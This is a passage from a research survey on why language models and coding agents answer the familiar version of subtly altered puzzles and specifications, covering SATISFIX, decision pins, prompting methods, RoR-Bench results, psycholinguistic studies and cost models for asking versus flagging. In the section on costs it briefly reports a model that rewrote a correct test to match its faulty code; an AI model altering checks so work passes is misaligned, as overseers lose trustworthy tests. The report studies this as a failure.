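| DeCRIM | 44.25 | 47.9 | 3.39 | $0.65 |
| ProgCo | 46.24 | 51.1 | 4.12 | $0.81 |
| Self-Refine | 46.24 | 70.2 | 10.14 | $2.02 |
| SATISFIX | 50.22 | 58.6 | 4.80 | $0.90 |

SATISFIX solved about seven more tasks per run than the unmodified agent. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain that difference. Its lead over Self-Refine is less certain because Self-Refine's scores varied more. Two other models also improved on DeepSWE, DeepSeek V4 Flash from 53.3% to 57.1% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42.3% to 47.8%.

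The advisor role seems to matter most. When Wang and Zhang removed it and asked the agent directly about its departures, the success rate fell from 49.6% to 43.4%, the same as the unmodified agent's. Keeping the role but skipping the reconsideration messages gave 47.8%, and an ordinary request to review the plan gave 44.2%. But each figure comes from a single run, and the drop to 43.4% amounts to a difference of seven tasks. The unmodified agent's score had a standard deviation of about three points between runs, so these results are only suggestive.

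As the explanation predicts, SATISFIX helped GPT-5.6-Luna most on the 61 of 113 tasks where the model reported and reconsidered at least one case of satisficing. On those tasks, SATISFIX solved 55.7% and the unmodified agent 47.1%. On the other 52, the scores were 42.3% and 40.9%. But reconsidering many choices at once may do harm. On 36 tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered three or more cases, SATISFIX solved 44.4% and the unmodified agent 54.2%.

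Two language models labeled the reports, and a person checked only the labels where the models disagreed. A report also doesn't prove that the planned choice would break the requirement. Users might still value the reports as disclosure, but Wang and Zhang measured only whether the agent completed the task.

### Executable records of decisions

Mitsui's method deals with choices that a requirement leaves open. A request for a function that computes a sphere's volume, for example, may not specify what to do with a negative radius. A *decision pin* records such a choice in three parts:

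- *d*, the open question, such as how to treat a negative radius
- *x*, an input that separates the possible answers, such as `volume_sphere(-2)`
- *v*, the result that a person chose, such as raising an error

To create a pin, a model first lists the open questions. For each question, it writes two throwaway programs that differ only in how they answer it. The system runs both programs on a proposed input and keeps the input only if the results differ. For example, given a radius of −2, one program raises an error and the other returns −33.51. A person picks one of the two results, and later code must reproduce it.

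Mitsui tested this on 40 small Python tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The models produced pins that isolated the intended choice in 85% and 90% of the tasks, respectively. On 703 independently written programs, the pins agreed with the benchmark's own check 96% to 97% of the time. The 24 disagreements came from three tasks. The pin alone was wrong in ten of them, the benchmark's check alone in ten, and both in four. One pin had recorded a value from a faulty program, so it rejected ten correct programs.

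A pin also works as an instruction. When the prompt included one, all 210 generated programs gave the recorded result for the pin's input, though the models had seen both the input and the result. On other inputs, pins did no better than a written rule that stated exactly when it applied, but a pin can also be used to test the code.

Mitsui also tested written rules that went against what a model would otherwise do. Claude Sonnet 5 followed them in most attempts on 9 of 10 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 10 of 11. Both failures involved a rule that invalid input must raise an error, which left the models to decide what counted as invalid. In another case, an earlier decision required `octagonal_number(3.5)` to return 29.75. When the prompt also contained the rule about invalid input, both models treated 3.5 as invalid and raised an error. Removing that rule restored the right answer, but removing any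 of the ten other rules did not. Neither model identified the problem when asked five times each whether the rules conflicted, but running the recorded input revealed it immediately.

The rounding rule has the same weakness. "Round halves up" is ambiguous for a refund of −2.50. JavaScript's `Math.round` gives −2, while `ROUND_HALF_UP` in Python's decimal module gives −3. Once someone decides which answer is right, an extra test at −2.50 can check for it.

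None of the 40 tasks involves rounding, and the method for creating pins starts from choices that a requirement leaves open. If the specification already settles how to round halves, a model that lists open questions has no reason to include that one. Someone would first have to notice that the stated rule is unusual. They could then easily write a pin with the input 2.50 and the result 3, taking the result from the specification instead of a person's choice.

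### Costs and blind spots

The published costs come from tasks of very different sizes, so they show only roughly what each method requires.

| Method | Measured cost | Failures it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating test written by hand | None published | A replaced rule that nobody suspected; a wrong rule that gives the right output for the chosen input |
| One model-written test per rule | $6 to $7 per 1,000 small functions | A fault that the chosen input doesn't trigger; a misreading that the code and tests share |
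| SATISFIX | About $0.25 extra per DeepSWE task | A detail the agent never noticed; a departure it makes after it starts coding |
| Decision pin | Human time, not measured | A choice that nobody listed; errors on inputs other than the recorded one |

The biggest drawback of pins may be the human time they take. Only 37% to 40% of the points for which the models produced a separating input concerned the choice Mitsui had built into the task, so a person would also have to answer other questions. Mitsui also didn't test whether a system can recognize that a new request raises a question someone has already settled.

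A test can catch a replaced rule whatever the cause, even when the agent planned correctly and then wrote the usual code. SATISFIX would miss that error because it intervenes only once, before coding starts. But it can reveal a departure from the familiar task that nobody thought to test, if the agent has information about it.

Tests lose this advantage if the agent can edit them. Haeri and Ghelichi also had a model repair its code and tests together, and it sometimes rewrote a correct test to match faulty code. An agent that assumes halves round to even could do the same to a test that requires 2.50 to round to 3, so that test should be in a file the agent can't change.

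## Prompts that direct a model to the distinguishing detail

Changing the prompt can help a model act on an altered detail, but the measured gains are modest and can come with false alarms. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) told models to take each problem literally. Average accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points on altered problems and fell by about 3 on the originals. About half of that fall came from Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose score on the originals dropped from 82% to 44%.

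The table sorts the main methods by what they change. Researchers have tested few of them on both altered and unaltered problems.

| Method | What changes | Tested on near misses? | Tested on unaltered items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, or instruction to read literally | A sentence comes before the problem | Yes | Yes |
| Solved examples | Other problems come before this one | Yes | Only in a test with unsolvable problems |
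| Repeating the question | The same words appear twice | No | Yes |
| Restating the question | The model first writes its own version | Only as part of a longer prompt | Yes |
| Naming the familiar version and listing differences | The model compares two tasks | No | No |
| Rewriting in a new setting | The familiar wording disappears | Yes | No |

### Matched pairs in RoR-Bench

Yan and colleagues' test set, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, all in Chinese. Seventeen annotators collected simple puzzles, mostly brain teasers and children's problems, and changed a condition in each. The altered version had to look as much like the original as possible, have only one reasonable answer, and require a completely different method, not just a different number.

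In one original problem, a boat travels at 15 km/h in still water. It goes downstream for 8 hours in a 3 km/h current, and the question is how long it takes to return. In the altered version, the boat *drifts* downstream, so it moves at only 3 km/h and covers 24 km. The return trip at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 added the boat's own speed anyway, got a distance of 144 km and gave the original problem's answer of 12 hours.

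The researchers tested 23 models from early 2025 or earlier. They tested two of these both with and without extended reasoning, which gives 25 sets of scores. On the text problems, accuracy was on average 52 points lower for the altered versions. GPT-4o, which graded the responses, also had trouble with the altered problems. Unless told not to, it questioned the problem instead of comparing the response with the official answer.

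### An instruction to read literally

Models might treat an alteration as a typing error and answer the unaltered problem instead. To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problem contained no errors and should be taken literally. The table gives accuracy on text problems for seven of the 25 sets.

| Model | Originals, plain prompt (%) | Originals, with instruction (%) | Altered, plain prompt (%) | Altered, with instruction (%) |
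|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9 | 79.0 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 72.4 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 44.4 | 20.9 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.7 | 61.8 | 21.4 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| Hunyuan Turbo-S | 86.1 | 86.6 | 19.4 | 17.3 |

The instruction raised the altered score in 23 of the 25 sets, but the best result was only 41%. Suspected typing errors therefore probably explain only part of the problem. A model could also disregard the assurance. In Jang and colleagues' study, one model dismissed a statement that its puzzle wasn't the Tower of Hanoi.

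The losses on the originals most clearly show how such an instruction affects ordinary problems. When Yan and colleagues read the responses, they found that models often became too strict about wording. One original describes a game in which you and a stranger each choose a side of a coin to show. She pays you 3 yuan for two heads and 1 yuan for two tails, and you pay her 2 yuan otherwise. Asked whether the game was fair, Gemini 2.0 Pro replied that the problem hadn't defined fairness. The standard answer is that the game is unfair, because if the stranger shows heads at random three times in eight, you lose an average of 1/8 yuan per round whatever you do.

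Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how common near misses are. Suppose it gains *G* points on altered problems and loses *L* points on ordinary ones. It improves overall accuracy only if the share of altered problems is above

*L* / (*G* + *L*).

This share is about 15% for GPT-4.5, 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 77% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. For o1, there was no measured loss to offset. Near misses probably make up much less than 15% of requests in most everyday use, so even a small loss on ordinary requests could outweigh the benefit. However, the calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and a user might accept several unnecessary objections to avoid one serious mistake.

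On image problems, the average score on the originals didn't change, but individual models' scores changed a lot, in opposite directions. GPT-4.5 lost 14 points on the originals and gained 23 on the altered versions, while Amazon's Nova Pro gained 10 on the originals and lost 15 on the altered versions. In one pair, the right answer is yes for the original and no for the altered version. If many pairs work like this, models could produce both patterns just by answering yes more or less often, without reading the images any better.

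A more explicit warning seems to have done less harm in another test. *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) paired math problems with "trap" versions that contain contradictions or have no solution. Telling models that a problem might be unsolvable helped them notice the traps without lowering their accuracy on the originals, especially for closed commercial models. By contrast, *VCSearch* (2024) describes a trade-off between handling faulty math problems and solving normal ones.

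An added sentence can also lower accuracy even if it doesn't mention errors or traps. In *TopoBench* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 solved 40% of hard bridge-building puzzles with the plain prompt, but only 24% to 30% with added instructions, some as short as one sentence, that were meant to stop it from committing to a wrong move too early. The test had 50 hard puzzles, so the difference is five to eight puzzles and may be partly due to chance.

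### Solved examples in the prompt

RoR-Bench also tested whether examples help. In one setup, the prompt included the original puzzle and its solution before the altered version. In another, it included one or five *other* altered puzzles with their solutions. The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, on altered text problems.

| Added to the prompt | Nine featured models | All 25 sets |
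|---|---|---|
| Instruction to read literally | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Original puzzle and solution | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Original puzzle and solution, plus the instruction | 12.5 | 7.8 |
| One other altered puzzle | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Five other altered puzzles | 10.3 | 6.0 |

The paper's main text gives results from the tests with examples only for the nine models it calls the most representative. Those models benefited more than the rest, and the average gains across all 25 sets are roughly half as large. These averages are approximate because Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and DeepSeek V3 have identical scores in all four tests with examples, which looks like a copying error.

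The highest score was 49%, which o1 achieved when given both the original puzzle and the instruction. This was still 37 points below its score on the original puzzles.

Yan and colleagues didn't run these prompts on unaltered problems, so nobody knows how many false alarms the examples cause. Five altered puzzles in a row could teach a model to expect a twist every time. The trap-problem experiments suggest mixing altered and ordinary examples as a remedy. A prompt with three trap problems and two ordinary ones worked better on traps than the written warning and also improved accuracy on the originals. Fine-tuning on trap problems helped with traps too, but it could lower accuracy on the originals.

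### Problems with no solution

Thirty-two of the altered text problems have no solution. In one, the solver must find the odd ball among several using an inaccurate balance. In another, two cars start 300 km apart and drive away from each other, and the solver must work out when they will meet. A few others require an answer unrelated to the facts given, such as the price of apples when the problem gives only the price of pears. These lack necessary information, so they aren't strictly near misses.

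Without help, no model recognized more than 14% of these problems as unsolvable. The table shows the effect of the literal-reading instruction and of one worked example of an unsolvable problem.

| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Instruction (%) | Unsolvable example (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 13 | 31 | 26 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 16 | 11 | 47 |
| o1 | 14 | 27 | 30 | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 | 23 | 25 | 36 |
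| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

GPT-4.5's rise from 13% to 58% is one of the largest improvements from any prompt in the study, but also one of the hardest to interpret. A model that answered "no solution" to every problem would score 100% here. Because the example in the prompt shows that "no solution" is an acceptable answer, GPT-4.5 may have given that answer too readily. Running the same prompt on solvable problems would have shown whether it did.

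### Phantom Recall and its three-step prompt

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to design a prompt around models' errors. They tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles. The leading models solved nearly all the originals, but the six closed models scored between 30% (GPT-4o) and 60% (o3) on the altered versions. In one altered puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle all choose to walk clockwise, so no two can collide head-on. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered that the probability of a collision was 3/4, which would be correct if the ants chose their directions at random.

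Some of the official answers are debatable. In one puzzle, a condemned man has to choose between a room with raging fires, a room with trained shooters and a room with lions that haven't eaten for three days. The official answer is the fire, because the text mentions a fireplace. The models' answer was the lions, on the grounds that they would be dead or too weak to attack. That answer is clearly wrong, because it makes sense only after a much longer fast.

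To classify the errors, the researchers collected 50 solutions from the five open models, split them into sentences and sorted the steps by their premise and conclusion:

- **Logically sound:** a correct premise leads to a correct conclusion.
- **Deductive failure:** a correct premise leads to a wrong conclusion.
- **Compounded failure:** the premise and the conclusion are both wrong.
- **Fortuitous correctness:** a wrong premise happens to lead to a correct conclusion.
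- **Declarative statement:** the sentence repeats a clue or an earlier finding.

About half of the steps were sound, and the two main kinds of failure together made up 25% to 35%. Among faulty premises, the most common problem was too little evidence for the conclusion (24% to 27%), followed by assumptions that the puzzle didn't support (21% to 23%). These percentages are rough because the GPT-4o classifier agreed with human labels only 71% of the time. The categories also don't identify which faulty steps came from the familiar puzzle, so we can't tell from them how many errors were template answers.

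The resulting prompt has three steps:

1. **Understand.** Read the problem twice, identify the question and list everything given.
2. **Solve.** Work step by step and check each step.
3. **Verify.** Check that the answer fits the question asked, has the right format and works in the original problem.

It also forbids memorized solutions, outside knowledge, assumptions about unstated facts and "standard" interpretations that the problem doesn't state. If information is missing, the model should reply that it can't solve the problem and say what is missing.

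| Model | Usual prompt (%) | Three-step prompt (%) | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7 | 56.4 | 10 |
| Phi 4 | 32.2 | 38.3 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9 | 35.6 | 7 |
| InternLM | 26.8 | 36.9 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 27.5 | 8 |

All five open models improved. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report a gain of about 10% for closed models, without giving each model's score. They refined the prompt by studying failures on benchmark problems. If those problems included the 149 puzzles, the gains would probably be smaller on new puzzles. They also claim that the steps and the prohibitions work better together than separately, but give no figures for either alone.

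The paper does not report testing this prompt on the 25 original puzzles, where false alarms would appear. Telling a model not to use memorized solutions could make it distrust a correct one, and letting it say that information is missing encourages objections like the one Gemini 2.0 Pro raised about the coin game.

The researchers also rewrote 43 open-ended altered puzzles as closed questions. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or wetting any fur, and the solver must explain how. In the closed version, the solver must choose whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The paper gives no separate scores for these versions. Whoever writes the options has to know the answer, so this method can improve a test but won't help a user who is stuck on the puzzle.

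### Repeating the question

Most language models process text from left to right, so they process the start of a prompt without information about what comes later. If the prompt contains the question twice, the model can process the second copy with the whole question available.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, compared single and doubled prompts on seven models. Without step-by-step reasoning, doubling significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods didn't help, so the gain came from the repeated words. The largest gains were on artificial list tasks, such as naming the 25th of 50 names, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. When the models reasoned step by step, doubling improved accuracy in only five of 28 tests and reduced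 it in one, perhaps because they often begin by repeating the question.

The older re-reading method places "Read the question again" between the two copies. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) found that it usually helped on 14 ordinary datasets, though ChatGPT's score on one set of algebra problems fell from 64% to 59%. Two or three readings worked best, and more made results worse. Repeating the question without the passage it refers to seems to help less. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no significant improvement on reading comprehension with three or five copies of the question.

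These studies used ordinary benchmarks, so they provide good evidence that repetition rarely harms performance on unaltered problems, but no evidence that it helps with near misses. A second copy of the boat problem repeats "drifting", but it also repeats all the wording that makes the problem look familiar.

Repeating only the altered detail might work better. When Yan and colleagues described the boat's movement as "floating" or as "drifting", o1 gave the template answer, but when they used both words together, its answer reflected the difference. However, o1 still got the problem with the two cars wrong even when they specified that the eastern car drives east and the western car drives west. These were informal conversations, and the user had to know which detail to emphasize.

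### Restating the question

A model can also put the question in its own words before answering. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rephrase and Respond*, asked GPT-4 to rephrase and expand each question, which raised its average accuracy on ten ordinary tasks from 65% to 90%. The method works well when the original question is unclear, such as when GPT-4 sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days. Two weaker models did slightly worse on one task with a two-step version of the method.

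The main experiments didn't include near misses, which are particularly risky to rephrase. If the model rewrites "drifting downstream" as "traveling downstream", it has restored the familiar problem and will probably solve that correctly instead of the problem it was given. On the ant puzzle, one model wrote that it was interpreting "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction", then gave the template answer. This restatement removed the detail that mattered, though the puzzle's odd wording may have encouraged it.

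Deng and colleagues' two-step version offers some protection against losing a detail in the rephrasing. One model, instructed to keep all the information, rephrases the question. The answering model then receives both versions, so it can still find a dropped detail in the original, though it has no instruction to look for discrepancies.

### Naming the familiar version and listing the differences

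A more direct prompt would ask the model to name any well-known problem that the request resembles, list the differences and decide which ones affect the solution. For the drifting boat, this works as follows:

1. **Name the familiar version.** A boat travels downstream under its own power for 8 hours, then returns.
2. **Write out its solution.** The downstream speed is 15 + 3 = 18 km/h, so the distance is 18 × 8 = 144 km. The upstream speed is 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, so the return trip takes 144 / 12 = 12 hours.
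3. **List the differences.** The boat drifts downstream instead of traveling under power.
4. **Check each step against the differences.** A drifting boat adds no speed of its own, so the downstream speed is 3 km/h and the distance is 3 × 8 = 24 km. The upstream speed is still 12 km/h.
5. **Redo the affected steps.** The return trip takes 24 / 12 = 2 hours.

The fourth step is also meant to prevent false alarms. If the request were about a ferry with the same speed, the model would list that difference but find that no step depends on it, so it would give the usual answer.

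No published study seems to have tested this prompt on altered puzzles or on originals. The closest evidence comes from RoR-Bench, where giving models the original puzzle and its solution raised scores by only 2.7 points on average. But models received the original as an example and weren't told to compare it with the altered puzzle. A solved example may encourage the model to copy the solution.

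That may have happened with another puzzle from the set. In the original, four people must cross a river with one swim ring that at most two can use at a time, so someone has to bring it back for the others. In the altered version, three of the four can swim and don't need the ring, so the two slowest can share it while the other two swim across, and nobody has to return. Even when the prompt included the original puzzle and its solution, o1's answer still had someone bring the ring back.

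A model that names the familiar version without checking for differences could make more mistakes. On RoR-Bench's image problems, OpenAI's models were much more likely than Claude to identify the famous illusion behind a picture. GPT-4o scored 87% on the originals and 15% on the altered versions, compared with 63% and 38% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to ask for the differences in the same prompt and to let the model answer that the request doesn't resemble any well-known problem.

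### Rewriting the puzzle in a new setting

Another approach is to rewrite the request so that it no longer resembles the familiar task. Malek and colleagues rewrote altered puzzles in new settings as an experimental control, and all nine models they tested scored 5 to 19 points higher. In practice, one model could rewrite a request and another could solve the new version without seeing the original.

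The boat problem might become one about a warehouse. A parcel rides for 8 minutes on a conveyor belt that moves at 3 meters per minute. A robot that normally travels at 15 meters per minute then carries it back against the belt. The distance is 24 meters and the robot moves against the belt at 12 meters per minute, so the return takes 2 minutes. Few readers would be tempted to add the robot's speed to the parcel's.

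The rewriting model has to preserve the detail that models tend to miss. If it writes that the *robot* drives down the belt for 8 minutes, it has restored the familiar problem, and the solver can't detect the mistake. Malek and colleagues could screen their rewritten puzzles because they already knew the right answers, but a user doesn't have those answers.

They also rewrote only altered puzzles, so the effect of rewriting the originals is unknown. Rewriting a famous puzzle would remove cues that help a model recall a correct solution. For hard originals, this could cause more errors than rewriting prevents on altered puzzles.

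### Steering attention to the detail

Someone who runs an open model can also change how strongly it responds to part of a prompt. Post-hoc Attention Steering (PASTA) makes selected attention heads give more weight to text the user marked. Selective Prompt Anchoring, developed for code generation, compares the model's next-word scores with and without the marked text and amplifies the difference. Neither method works through an ordinary chat window, which doesn't give access to the model's attention or next-word scores.

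Both also need someone to mark the right words. A user who knows that "drifting" matters could mark it, but could also explain in the prompt that the boat's engine is off. A separate system could choose the words by comparing the request with a stored template, but it would still have to decide which differences matter.

More attention to the detail doesn't always help. Ortu and colleagues found that some attention heads in GPT-2 suppress the word they attend to, so the choice of heads is crucial. Emphasis could also cause false alarms by making an unimportant word seem significant. To measure this, researchers could emphasize random words in unaltered puzzles and count how many correct answers become wrong.

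## Deciding whether an odd detail is a slip or intended

A model that notices an altered detail still has to decide whether the user meant it, because people misquote familiar tasks. Someone who writes about 15 purple chameleons may want the altered puzzle, or may have mistyped the 13 in the original. The best response depends on how likely a slip is and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Human readers face the same problem and often overlook the detail. In one experiment, 200 people gave the familiar answer to 52.6% of altered trivia questions, although they could have said the question couldn't be answered. Recent tests of whether coding agents ask questions involve missing information, so they provide little evidence about how agents handle odd details.

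### Weighing the meaning against the error

In *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) tested the *noisy-channel* account of comprehension. On this account, readers allow for the possibility that an error has changed what the writer meant to say. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese*, write it as

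P(*s*ᵢ | *s*ₚ) ∝ P(*s*ᵢ) × P(*s*ᵢ → *s*ₚ).

Here *s*ₚ is the sentence the reader perceives and *s*ᵢ is a sentence the writer may have intended. P(*s*ᵢ) is how likely a writer is to intend *s*ᵢ, and P(*s*ᵢ → *s*ₚ) is the chance that an error would turn *s*ᵢ into *s*ₚ. The reader multiplies the two for each possible intended sentence and compares the results.

For example, "The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter. Hardly anyone would mean that, and it's easy to leave out the word "to", so a reader may conclude that the daughter received the candle. "The ball kicked the girl" is just as absurd, but a writer who meant "The ball was kicked by the girl" would have had to leave out two words.

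*Language processing over a noisy channel*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Gibson, reports that participants took implausible sentences literally 93.4% of the time when the plausible version was two changes away, but only 56.1% of the time when it was one change away. A missing word led to fewer literal readings (46.0%) than an extra word (66.1%). The 56.1% rate fell to 42.7% when half of the 60 filler sentences contained errors, and rose to 72.6% when the share of implausible sentences was instead raised from 1 in 8 to 5 in 16.

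A model could use similar clues. An odd detail is more likely to be a slip if the message has typing errors elsewhere, and less likely if the same user has sent a series of deliberately altered puzzles.

The formula also shows why two near misses can call for different responses. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 people who send a chameleon puzzle want the original and 10 want the version with 15 purple chameleons. If one in 100 of the 990 types 15 by mistake, there will be about 10 slips for every 10 deliberate changes, so the probability that a 15 is a slip is about 0.5. Now suppose the same split between people who want the original wolf puzzle and people who want the goat-only version. People are much less likely to leave out the wolf, the cabbage and the eating rules by accident. If one in 10,000 of those who want the original does so, the probability that a goat-only puzzle is a slip is only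 about 0.01.

The reasoning model that dismissed "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo made a poor inference by this standard, because hardly any typing error could produce that statement.

The number of changes needed to correct a sentence is only a rough guide to how likely the error is. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, asked people to correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed". The writer may have meant "gifts", which is one letter away, or "is", which is a different word. Writers get the verb wrong more often, and the participants' corrections were broadly consistent with those error rates. To judge equally well whether an odd detail in a request is a slip, a model would need to know how often people misquote a puzzle or a specification in a particular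 way, and studies of single sentences can't show that.

Researchers disagree about how people arrive at nonliteral readings. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, some think readers derive the wrong meaning from the sentence, while others think they understand it correctly but make a mistake when answering a question about it. A model can use the formula to work out which reading is more probable, whichever explanation is right.

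### How many animals Moses took on the Ark

When a quiz asks how many of each animal Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although in the Bible Noah took them. This is called the *Moses illusion*. The question about Noah is the familiar template, the name Moses is the altered detail, and "two" is the template answer.

People might notice the wrong name, assume the questioner meant Noah and answer helpfully. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) tested this in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* by giving people an easy way to object. In the experiment with 200 people, each answered 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. The options always included "This question can't be answered in this form", and the instructions warned that some questions were impossible to answer.

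Participants chose that option for about 32% of the altered questions and 2% of the ordinary ones, so they rarely raised false alarms but missed most of the alterations. Lack of knowledge and lack of effort explain little of this. Excluding questions whose key term a participant couldn't supply afterwards lowered the rate of familiar answers by only about two percentage points. In another experiment, offering up to €12 for correct answers, with deductions for wrong ones, reduced the average number of familiar answers from 9.6 to 8.1 out of 20.

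An earlier experiment by Reder and Kusbit, which Speckmann and Unkelbach describe, also suggests that people overlook the name. One group had to answer literally, and another had to ignore minor mistakes. If people normally noticed the mistake and chose to ignore it, answering literally should have been easier because it leaves out a step, but errors and response times indicated that it was harder.

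The illusion disappears when the wrong name is Nixon, who has nothing to do with the Bible. The noisy-channel account can explain this, since a writer who means Noah is more likely to write Moses than Nixon by mistake. But it doesn't easily explain why people gave the familiar answer so often after a warning that some questions were impossible. The warning should have made them less willing to assume a slip.

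People who miss an altered detail may still sense that something is wrong. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025), participants answered quickly while doing a second task, then had a chance to reconsider. Those who gave the familiar answer to an altered question were less confident than when they answered ordinary questions, even in their rushed first response. Some participants avoided the illusion without needing time to reflect.

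### Brain recordings of missed anomalies

Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, measured electrical brain responses to questions such as "After an air crash, where should the survivors be buried?" People often fail to notice that survivors are alive because the word fits the topic so well. When participants missed such an anomaly, the recordings showed no evidence that the brain had detected it unconsciously. Sanford and colleagues conclude that people hadn't used the part of the word's meaning that mattered.

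*Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007), a thesis that Sanford supervised, gives more detailed measurements of this kind. Between 500 and 900 milliseconds after the critical word, the average voltage along the middle of the scalp was 8.3 microvolts for anomalies that readers reported, 5.0 for those they missed and 6.7 for ordinary words. Only the reported anomalies therefore produced a more positive response than ordinary words. Between 200 and 500 milliseconds, missed anomalies produced a slightly more negative voltage than ordinary words, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Bohan considers this weak evidence of unconscious processing and says it needs replication.

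Scalp recordings are too coarse to prove that the brain registered nothing, and they don't necessarily conflict with the drop in confidence that Beucler and colleagues found. Bohan's participants had to report anomalies, so anyone with a strong suspicion would probably have reported it, while someone answering a trivia question could feel unsure and still choose "two".

The brain's response to a *noticed* anomaly also varies between languages. Tune, Schlesewsky and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-linguistic variation in the neurophysiological response to semantic processing*, found an additional negative response, the N400, in German speakers but not in English speakers.

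### When to answer, flag or ask

A model that has noticed an odd detail can answer the request as written, answer the familiar version or ask which one the user meant. If it answers, it can also state which version it used. For the farmer and his goat, it might say, "The farmer needs one trip. The classic puzzle, which also has a wolf and a cabbage, takes seven."

Suppose that a wrong reading costs 10 and a question costs 1. A flag costs 0.2 because the user has to read it, but it reduces the cost of a wrong reading to 3 because the user can correct the mistake sooner. These costs are invented. If *p* is the probability of a slip, the expected costs are as follows:

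| Response | Expected cost | Cheapest when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Answer literally | 10*p* | below 0.03 |
| Answer literally and flag | 0.2 + 3*p* | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Ask | 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Answer the familiar version and flag | 0.2 + 3(1 − *p*) | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| Answer the familiar version | 10(1 − *p*) | above 0.97 |

Each threshold is the point where two responses have the same expected loss. Answering literally has the same expected loss with or without a flag when 10*p* = 0.2 + 3*p*, so *p* = 0.2/7, or about 0.03. A flagged literal answer has the same expected loss as asking a question when 0.2 + 3*p* = 1, so *p* = 0.8/3, or about 0.27. The upper thresholds mirror these.

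Under the probabilities invented earlier, the model should answer the goat question literally (*p* = 0.01) and ask about the chameleons (*p* = 0.5). For the chameleon question, asking has an expected loss of 1, compared with 1.7 for a flagged answer and 5 for a plain one.

Higher stakes make it worthwhile to flag or ask at much lower probabilities of a wrong reading. The next table changes the penalty for a wrong reading, whether flagged or not, and keeps the penalties for asking and flagging the same.

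| Cheapest response | Stakes a tenth as high | Original stakes | Stakes ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer literally | below 0.29 | below 0.03 | below 0.003 |
| Answer literally and flag | 0.29 to 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.003 to 0.027 |
| Ask | never | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.027 to 0.973 |
| Answer the familiar version and flag | 0.50 to 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.97 | 0.973 to 0.997 |
| Answer the familiar version | above 0.71 | above 0.97 | above 0.997 |

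At the lowest stakes, which may apply to a puzzle in a chat, the model should never ask for clarification, and for the chameleons it should answer and flag the odd detail. At the highest stakes, even a 1% chance of a slip justifies a flag.

A flag is useful only if the user can still correct the mistake. If an agent deletes files and then explains how it interpreted the instruction, the flag comes too late. Suppose a wrong reading then causes a loss of 9 with a flag and 10 without one. Flagging never has the lowest expected loss, and the agent should ask whenever *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9.

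Users may also miss the flag, just as readers miss the wrong name in the Moses question. If they overlook half of all flags, the average penalty for a flagged wrong reading rises from 3 to 6.5. The model should then lower its threshold for asking from 0.27 to about 0.12.

One wrong reading may also do more harm than the other. If a coding agent obeys a slip, the user can find the faulty rule in the specification. If it replaces an intended rule, the specification looks right and the fault is only in the code. Suppose this second mistake is three times as harmful as before, with a harm of 30 without a flag and 9 with one. The agent should then ask before implementing the common rule unless *p* is at least about 0.91, instead of 0.73.

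All these thresholds depend on the model estimating *p* well. A model that is wrongly certain the odd detail is a slip will give the template answer without flagging it, however high the stakes.

### Clarifying questions from coding agents

Recent tests of coding agents mainly examine whether they ask questions when a request is incomplete or unclear. *ClarEval* (2026) alters short programming tasks by omitting information, removing a constraint or replacing a precise term with a vague one. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to ask questions if the request is ambiguous, underspecified or missing critical details.

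An odd detail may not meet any of those conditions. The historian's leap-year rule, that every year divisible by four is a leap year, is clear and complete. An agent could follow the prompt exactly and never ask whether the historian meant to leave out the exception for century years.

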